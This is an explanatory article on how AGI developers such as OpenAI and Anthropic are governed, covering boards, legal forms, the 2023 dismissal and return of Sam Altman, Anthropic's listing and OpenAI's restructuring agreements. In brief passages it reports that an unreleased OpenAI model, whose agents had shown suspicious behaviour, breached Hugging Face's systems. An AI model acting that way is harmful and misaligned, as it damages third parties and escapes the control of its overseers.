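# How organisations that pursue AGI are governed: boards, advisers, staff, volunteers and openness

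## Boards, advisers, staff and volunteers in organisations that pursue AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines it in more economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AGI organisation is a company, nonprofit or collaboration that states AGI as its aim, or that trains models either as steps towards AGI or in response to others pursuing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud train competing models.

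Each of these organisations has internal rules about who can appoint and remove people, who can stop a model and who can only give advice. The rules matter to outsiders because a few people make decisions that put many others at risk. Anthropic has seven directors, and it has said that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe such a danger as an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. They add that regulators may know less than the companies do, and that a developer can move its research to another country, so more depends on the companies' own restraint than in most industries.

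People disagree about how large the risk is. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Internal rules are worth examining whether or not his estimate is right, because a safety decision could seriously harm people who had no say in it. A safety decision here means a decision to train, test, deploy, release, delay or withdraw a model, when possible harm is a main consideration in that decision.

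### The parties and their ordinary powers

The board of directors has final legal authority over an organisation. Directors act as a body, by vote, and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and the purposes or people it serves. Most directors of large companies have other jobs. KSL reported in October 2026 that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, one of whom, Vas Narasimhan, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A director in that position depends heavily on what the executives choose to report.

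Executives run the organisation from day to day. They decide what to train, how much computing power to use and when to release the result, unless the board has reserved the decision for itself. Most safety decisions therefore start with executives, who settle many of them themselves.

Founders choose a company's legal form, but founding it does not give them a permanent office in it. Any power they keep comes from board seats, executive posts, shares or the loyalty of staff. Anthropic's seven founders have used shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) explained that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share.

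Investors buy shares, which in an ordinary company carry votes for directors, but some companies give investors little or no vote. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale to other technology companies, yet its public stockholders cannot outvote the founders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shares for its business partners generally carry no votes. Investors can still influence a company that needs more money from them. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments. Because of that gap, Anthropic has to care what future investors think, regardless of who elects its board.

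Employees usually have no vote on what their employer does, but they can object, refuse a task, resign or take a concern outside the organisation. Scarce skills make their threat to leave serious. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from staff, Microsoft and other investors brought him back within five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). Anthropic has created a class of shares that gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters.

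Advisers offer expertise, but organisations don't have to follow their advice. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, as a senior counsellor who works with the company's leaders on national security. The post may give him considerable influence, but the announced role does not include a vote on decisions about models.

Volunteers contribute work without being employed or paid. They have whatever say the project chooses to give them, and they can stop whenever they like. If the project publishes its code, they can also copy it and continue the work separately. Donors give money to a charity and receive no shares. They may attach conditions to a gift before making it, but afterwards their main power is to withhold future gifts.

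### Legal forms

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, and the directors work for the stockholders' financial benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, returns to stockholders should prevail when safety and profit conflict. In practice, under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with care. A cautious board therefore has room to give up some profit for safety, but the law does not require directors to do so.

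A subsidiary is a company that another company, the parent, controls, usually because the parent owns its shares and so chooses its directors. Anyone who wants to know who governs a subsidiary has to look at the parent.

A charity, or nonprofit corporation, has no owners and may not distribute profits. Its directors serve a stated mission and typically choose their own successors. In the United States, a state attorney general oversees its use of charitable assets. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see two weaknesses in this structure. First, a charity cannot sell shares, which are the largest source of money for computing; OpenAI began as a charity and found that donations were not enough. Second, the board may be accountable to almost no one, because it picks its own successors and has no stockholders who could vote it out or sue it.

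The public benefit corporation (PBC), a compromise between the two, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance is legally weak, because a board that considers safety and then chooses revenue has probably met it. In Delaware, only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the public purpose as a pretext and that little in the PBC form would prevent this.

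The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later, the company was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

Trustees manage a purpose trust to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trust can hold shares in a company like any other stockholder. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds one special share, which lets it elect directors but has no economic value.

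An unincorporated collaboration is a group of people who work together without forming a legal entity. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained and published language models, worked this way from 2020 until it became a nonprofit institute in 2023. Such a group normally cannot sign a contract or employ anyone, so a member or a friendly organisation has to own the servers and accounts. Owning them gives that member or organisation power over releases that is not written in any charter.

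OpenAI and Anthropic have combined these forms, placing a body without a profit motive over or beside a company that can sell shares. There is some precedent in Denmark, where charitable foundations own many businesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that such businesses generally do as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social conduct, and it comes from ordinary industries. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also object that caution at one developer does little good if its competitors rush ahead, a problem that no legal form can solve by itself.

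### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a public benefit corporation, controlled by a charity, wants to build a model that writes and repairs software. The research team proposes a training run, and the executives grant it the computing power. At this point a researcher can object, and the chief executive can refuse or pause the run. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's leaders stopped two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and kept their largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). The imagined company's board may not know about the run unless the company's rules require executives to report one of this size.

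The model then goes through tests. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities call for which tests, safeguards and approvals. The testers at the imagined company find that the model can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them without help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports such a finding about Astra, the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and so require stronger safeguards. A finding like this gives fairly junior staff real influence, because it changes what the company's rules allow. However, the company can rewrite those rules, as OpenAI was doing that same summer while its models approached or crossed the thresholds in its framework. OpenAI described the new safeguards as tougher, and they may well be, but it made the decision to change them itself.

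Next, employees start to use the model inside the company, before anyone outside has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own tests and monitoring. Separate checks make sense because a model may cause harm before its release. The Free Press Journal reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. If the imagined board reviews only public releases, it will consider such harm only after it has happened.

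Organisations can bring in outside assessors before a release. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring four organisations inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols cover a secure workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Assessors working on these terms can uncover a problem and make it awkward to ignore, but this gives them much less power than a veto would.

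In the imagined company, an internal safety group recommends that the chief executive delay the release. The sales staff want to launch, and a large investor calls to ask about revenue. An outside adviser sides with the safety group. The chief executive weighs all this and decides to release with extra safeguards. Two engineers who think the safeguards are inadequate can resign or, if they have a channel to the board, appeal to it.

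The safety committee of the charity's board can still refuse to approve the release. If it has a right of approval, its refusal stops the release and, at least formally, overrules the chief executive. Investors may then hold back money and staff may threaten to leave, which could force the committee to give way. The charity appoints the directors here, while in other organisations a trust or the stockholders do. Those who appoint directors can replace them if they decide badly, but a replacement takes time and is more likely to affect the next model than this one.

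The company has no donors or volunteers, so neither group has had a part in any of this. In a volunteer project, the chain could be as short as one person with the password to the account that publishes the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off later, but once a developer has released open weights (the model's trained parameters), other people have copies that they can run and alter and that no board can recall.

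### The main organisations in late 2026

| Organisation | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a charity (OpenAI Foundation) | The Foundation appoints every director | Management; the Foundation, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; stockholders elect the rest, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Management; the board. The trust acts only through its choice of directors |
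| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Google | Google, as parent | Management; Google |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Stockholders | Management; the board |
| xAI | For-profit, part of SpaceX | SpaceX's stockholders, chiefly Elon Musk | Management; SpaceX's board |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | For-profit companies | Stockholders or a parent company | Management; the board |

OpenAI's *Our structure* is the source for the power of appointment. The power to halt a release comes from an assessment by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had asked two state attorneys general to block the company's earlier restructuring plan. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), read the same document as letting the founders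 and employees together overrule the trust, so four seats out of seven may not settle a serious dispute. The last four rows are based on ordinary company law because the Future of Life Institute lists these developers as for-profit companies and records no special body over them.

Stockholder arrangements vary widely. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's spread it among seven people. At Meta, activist stockholders had tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

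### Control, transparency, accountability and legitimacy

Control is the power to make a decision or to choose and remove those who make it. It is formal when a charter, contract or statute grants it, and effective when its holder can exercise it even though others resist. Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can get information about what an organisation does and why. Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. Legitimacy is a body's right to make decisions for others, whether or not they believe it has that right.

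Anthropic's prospectus shows transparency without much accountability to its readers. *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (UA.News, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the company told prospective buyers that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from buyers' interests, and that neither's voting rights depended on the size of their economic stake. Buyers could learn exactly who would hold control before they paid, but afterwards they could not vote out a majority of the board, though they could sell their shares or perhaps go to court. The disclosure also did not give the founders or trustees a right to take risks on behalf of people who own no shares and have never used the product.

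## Control: who can appoint, dismiss and overrule

A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to make the dismissal last. It then has formal control without effective control. In most companies this difference stays hidden, because directors and executives settle their disputes before anyone calls a vote. It became visible at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and he was reinstated within five days.

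### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a limited liability company. The company could take investors' money, but it capped what investors and employees could earn, and any excess would go to the charity. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss, describes the charity's control over the company as complete. Formally, the charity's directors could therefore overrule both founders and investors.

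OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who now directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University.

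On 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman was not at the meeting. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made its job harder. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, also cite a press source who blamed a difference of culture, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercial products and Sutskever's side favouring the charity's mission. The board did not publicly cite a dangerous model, so the dismissal was not a safety decision. It still mattered for safety, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them will struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release.

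The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Brockman said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of the management team who had known in advance. The board made her interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch.

By then investors and employees were pressing the directors to take Altman back. On 20 November Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with capital and computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board, with Murati's name first. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.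 Weiss adds that investors were reportedly considering writing off their OpenAI holdings entirely. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put a pending sale of their shares in doubt. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had also tried to pressure her, which she regarded as intimidation.

On 22 November Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, whom the employees had asked for by name, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took the third seat. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it, has alleged that Altman hand-picked the new directors and that Microsoft approved them. The outgoing directors did keep Altman and Brockman off the board at first, although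 Altman later regained his seat.

A law firm later reviewed the dismissal, cleared Altman and concluded that the board had not needed to fire him, according to the news site The Decoder. Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the reviewers reached their conclusion or shared the report inside or outside the company. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell what evidence the firm weighed. The conclusion is also narrow, because a board doesn't have to show that a dismissal was necessary and may dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts him.

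### What directors and executives have said since

Toner gave her fullest early account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim check of her account, counts five examples supporting that charge. In the best-known example, the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Toner also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

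Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable form reached trial in the spring of 2026. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said under oath that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any real communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This agrees with Toner's account, but Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

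Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and at times deceived her. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and had pressed the directors to give fuller reasons for dismissing him. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A senior executive could therefore share much of the board's view of Altman and still work to undo his dismissal.

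Murati also said Altman once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, which examined models before their release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If she is right, the rule that sent models to that board depended on executives applying it honestly.

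Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman before the vote (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

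In November 2026 Nilay Patel asked Toner on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge, whether she would vote the same way again. She said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that, when asked whether Altman can be trusted, Toner said the situation is already bad if hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that bring in more people with a wider range of views.

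### Does the power to dismiss give control?

A board that can dismiss the chief executive controls the organisation only if four conditions hold. OpenAI's experience is relevant to all four.

1. The board can lawfully dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board could and did, and it installed two successors within two days.
2. The directors know enough to judge when to step in. OpenAI's directors often may not have. If Toner and Zilis are right about ChatGPT, the board had no chance to consider the company's most important release before the public saw it.
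3. The staff, money and computing power stay with the organisation when the chief executive leaves. At OpenAI all of these could leave, and most of the staff threatened to.
4. A chief executive who could lose the job will follow the board's wishes in order to keep it. This holds only if the chief executive expects a dismissal to last.

The board lost control of OpenAI in November 2023 because the assumption about staff, money and computing power failed. Nothing in the charity's structure obliged the four directors to back down. They could have kept their seats and governed whatever was left, which might have been an organisation of about 30 employees whose main supplier had just hired its former leaders. The employees never had to carry out their threat to leave, and some might have stayed if the board had refused to back down. But the directors had only days to guess how many would go, and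 a wrong guess could have ended OpenAI.

A kinder view of the structure is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave a short reason without examples, and they changed their choice of interim chief executive over a weekend. They had warned one executive, who was not persuaded. In their letter, employees attacked how the board had dismissed Altman and Brockman, and called the directors incompetent to oversee the company. More people might have accepted the decision if the directors had shown staff on the first day what Sutskever had spent months collecting.

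The four directors may have had a reason for secrecy, though. The board chose its own members, so each director had a say in who joined next. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day Altman returned, argued that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board over a page in a little-read paper. Her departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing directors who agreed with him. This is an outsider's inference, and Altman would have had that majority only if one of the three other remaining directors had sided with him and Brockman. But if the four directors feared something similar, consulting staff and investors first would have given Altman time to act before they did.

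To prepare well, the board would have had to agree on a successor, win over senior staff and get a promise from Microsoft to keep supplying computing power. This would have put it in a much stronger position, but mainly because the people it depended on had agreed to support it, which the charity's founding documents could not ensure. The directors' mistakes probably made the reversal faster and more complete than it had to be, but even a well-run dismissal would have needed the consent of employees and investors who stood to lose money by it. One case cannot show how much the mistakes and the need for consent each contributed to the reversal.

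### Informal control in start-ups

Weiss argues that OpenAI's difficulty is common. In an ordinary start-up, the founders control the board at first, and investors gain seats and vetoes with each round of funding. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave much of the formal control to outsiders with no financial stake, whom Weiss calls "alignment stewards". He asks whether the idea could work in principle, rather than judging it on the record of two companies.

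His main doubt concerns informal control, meaning the influence of anyone who has something the company cannot do without. Venture capital firms usually pay in instalments, so a start-up that is running out of cash has to keep them happy. If one refuses to pay the next instalment, other investors take this as a warning and offer worse terms or nothing. Large technology companies can supply computing power and data as well as money. Deals involving corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. A founder with rare skills or a famous name can also threaten to leave, and investors may think the company is worth little without that person.

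Weiss uses an example to show why even a perfectly public-spirited steward might give in to an investor. A start-up has a product with some net value to society. A safety feature would raise this value by 10 but make the product less profitable. An investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes before releasing the product, the value to society is zero.

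| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Steward's choice without the threat | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release; the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

If the product is harmful with or without the feature, the threat changes nothing. If it is harmful only without the feature, the steward lets the company close, and society loses a product that could have been safe. The steward gives in when the unsafe version still does more good than harm. So a director may release a less safe model without being corrupt or insincere, because the only alternative looks worse. Weiss notes that only a steward determined to minimise risk above all else could fully resist such pressure,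 and he thinks such a person would harm society in other ways.

OpenAI's directors faced a worse choice than the one in this example. Refusing would not have stopped the work, because the employees could have continued it at Microsoft without oversight from the charity's directors. A steward who values that outcome at −8 would give in and release a harmful product worth −5. The example assumes, however, that the investor will carry out the threat. An investor who ruins a promising company loses money too, so a steward who suspects a bluff may do better to refuse.

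Weiss concludes that the way to find out who controls an AI start-up is to ask whose departure would harm it most. On that basis, he thinks the Not For Private Gain campaign was right to care about the charity's power to fire executives and directors but relied on it too heavily. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Such a law would strengthen directors' formal position and make it harder for a company to remove the committee under pressure, but it would not stop staff or investors from leaving.

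### Do independent directors make better decisions?

Even a steward with full effective control might decide badly. Weiss argues that managers can harm the public either because their interests conflict with the public's or because they mean well but misjudge the risk. Appointing people with no financial stake reduces the conflict but does less to improve judgement, because founders usually understand their own technology better than part-time directors do.

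How much this matters depends on the product. If an AI system controls nuclear missiles, a loss of control would obviously be catastrophic, and the hard question is the technical one of how likely that is. If a system picks songs, the technology may be simple but its effects on culture hard to foresee, so directors with a policy background may judge it better. Weiss expects founders to have the advantage where the risk is mainly technical, and thinks they may then make better decisions despite their interest in profit.

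He also describes a problem of trust. If the founders correctly advise the board that a product is safe, directors who suspect them of caring about money may still block it, and the public loses something useful. The directors would have much less reason to doubt advice against a release, since it would go against the founders' financial interest.

The evidence from OpenAI complicates this argument. If Toner's account is accurate, Altman was partly responsible for the directors' ignorance, and giving executives more authority because they know more would reward them for withholding information. Founders also differ in what they know. Brockman testified that when the founders argued over control in about 2017, a major concern was that Musk did not know AI and would not spend the time to get good at it, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*.

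### Control through a founder's votes

In that argument, Altman testified, Musk wanted "total control" of any for-profit company at the start and promised to reduce it over time. Altman doubted that he would, because in his experience the leaders of successful start-ups rarely give up power. The other founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while controlling it. Musk replied that he had not thought about it much and might pass control to his children. Altman had a legal interest in presenting Musk this way, but the question applies to any company that one person controls through shares, because an heir can inherit the votes without anyone having judged whether the heir should make safety decisions.

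Meta and xAI work this way today. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. The board can formally dismiss him, but he can replace the directors, so a dismissal he opposed would be unlikely to last. His power comes from his votes, whereas the people who prevailed over OpenAI's directors had no vote on the matter.

Musk still controls xAI, which gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024. That status had been a weak protection for the public, but it gave xAI's directors a legal duty to consider a public purpose, which outsiders could point to. Musk also holds most of the voting power at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The merger lets SpaceX's directors overrule xAI's managers, but it added no one who could overrule Musk.

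Founder control has some advantages for safety. A founder who wants to delay a model can accept the lost revenue without fearing that stockholders will vote in someone else. Outsiders also know whom to hold responsible. But voting control also protects a founder who ignores a warning, and the remaining checks are then mostly informal. Employees can resign, and lenders or business partners can refuse to deal with the company. Much the same pressures brought Altman back, and the people who apply them may care more about pay or revenue than about safety.

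### OpenAI's present position

The 2025 restructuring left a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, at the top of OpenAI. In February 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one left of the four who voted to dismiss Altman. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. With a larger board, a single vacancy matters less than it did in 2023. Having Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, on the board partly addresses Weiss's worry about technical skill, although Taylor has described his own job as governance, not day-to-day operations.

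The directors therefore still have the formal power to replace the chief executive, but they have not tried to use it against Altman since he returned. If they did, they would again need most of the staff to stay and the suppliers of capital and computing power to keep dealing with the company.

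## Duty to a mission: what OpenAI's directors owe and who can enforce it

Directors who can dismiss a chief executive need a standard for deciding when to do it. Fiduciary duty provides one. OpenAI's directors owe this duty partly to a purpose, which means they are legally obliged to use their powers to advance a stated aim, whether or not any owner gains from it. That aim is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Humanity as a whole cannot sue, so enforcement depends largely on who may sue on its behalf if the directors neglect the aim.

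### What the directors must serve

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and its directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. They may decide that a profitable product serves the mission, but they may not put investors' returns ahead of the mission.

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance its public purpose against other interests. The board decides how to weigh them and what to report about the good and harm the company does, according to Claims Journal's (2026) description of OpenAI's new form.

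OpenAI Group, the company under the Foundation, is a PBC with an exception written into its certificate of incorporation. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales and slightly reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the sales against the danger and release the model now. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the lost sales as a loss to stockholders. They could still argue that sales pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would gain from the delay, because both are claims about what benefits humanity. The rule removes one reason for a hasty release, but a director who wants the revenue can probably find another.

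Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that the latest no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, told the magazine that the omission would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. OpenAI still says online that its mission requires advancing safety along with capability, and the exception in the certificate applies specifically to safety. But the certificate leaves directors to work out what a mission of benefiting humanity requires when a model is both useful and dangerous.

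| Director of | Must serve | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The charity, its mission and the public | The attorneys general of Delaware and California; possibly a fellow director |
| An ordinary Delaware PBC | A balance of returns, affected interests and a public purpose | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| OpenAI Group, on safety and security | The mission alone | Stockholders, including the Foundation; the attorneys general, mainly through their power over the Foundation |

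Investors in OpenAI Group have little reason to sue a director for giving too much weight to investor returns. The Foundation has a reason to sue and the shares to do it, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing a board they belong to.

### How a court would judge them

Both OpenAI entities are Delaware corporations, so the business judgment rule protects their directors. To overcome it, a challenger usually has to show that the directors had a personal interest in the outcome, were grossly careless about the facts or acted in bad faith. If OpenAI's directors released a model that later helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers, they would very likely win in court, even if most experts would have voted against the release, as long as they had read the test results, asked about safeguards and had nothing to gain personally.

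The rule protects decisions, so it gives less protection to directors who never made one. Delaware also imposes a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and received no regular reports on food safety.

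OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so a court would probably not find that its directors had no oversight system at all. A plaintiff would have to prove that the directors knew about a problem and did nothing. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), staff had noticed suspicious behaviour among OpenAI's agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, the directors' ignorance would help their legal defence, even though it would reflect badly on their oversight.

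Delaware courts have also mostly limited the duty of oversight to cases where a company broke the law. In 2009 a Delaware court rejected oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because the losses came from a business risk. A claim over a dangerous but lawful AI release might fail for the same reason. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, may narrow this gap, because it exposes a developer to penalties for not following its own published safety framework. Directors who knowingly let the company ignore its framework would be tolerating a breach of law.

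OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework, which calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. The newer framework's rules have the clearest legal force, but they include no such commitment and mostly cover models that OpenAI deploys externally.

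### The October 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would not control, while the charity made grants for health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing its plans, and OpenAI agreed under pressure from them to leave the charity in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as the legal representative of the charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

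California and Delaware each agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The commitments made to California are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the charity signed on 27 October 2025. Those made to Delaware are largely the same.

After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group's shares, then worth $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Robert Bartlett, a law professor interviewed in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), called it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way.

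Stockholders other than the Foundation also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove a director, although the other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to favour it. Investors are unlikely to succeed often, but a director who wanted to block a very profitable model would know that investors could try to remove them.

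The Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of major assets and any new class of shares with voting rights in director elections. It must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. These protections depend on the Class N shares, which the memorandum leaves the Foundation's board free to give up. The attorney general would have three weeks to object or go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

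The SSC belongs to the Foundation. The memorandum provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is barred from being a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

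The agreements also cover the boards and what the public can learn:

- Most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who counts as independent.
- Within a year, at least one more director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training about their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.
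- The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met the deadline for the second director. That month, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published the report, and it expected one soon because a year would have passed in late October. It is unclear whether the report has appeared since.

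The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and use those principles to carry out its mission. Under the Charter's stop-and-assist pledge, OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Delaware's attorney general's office called the Charter a key concession. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the pledge is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI itself would also decide whether a competitor shared its values and was close enough to AGI. In 2026 the pledge was still on OpenAI's website, but the company had given little sign of how it would carry out the pledge.

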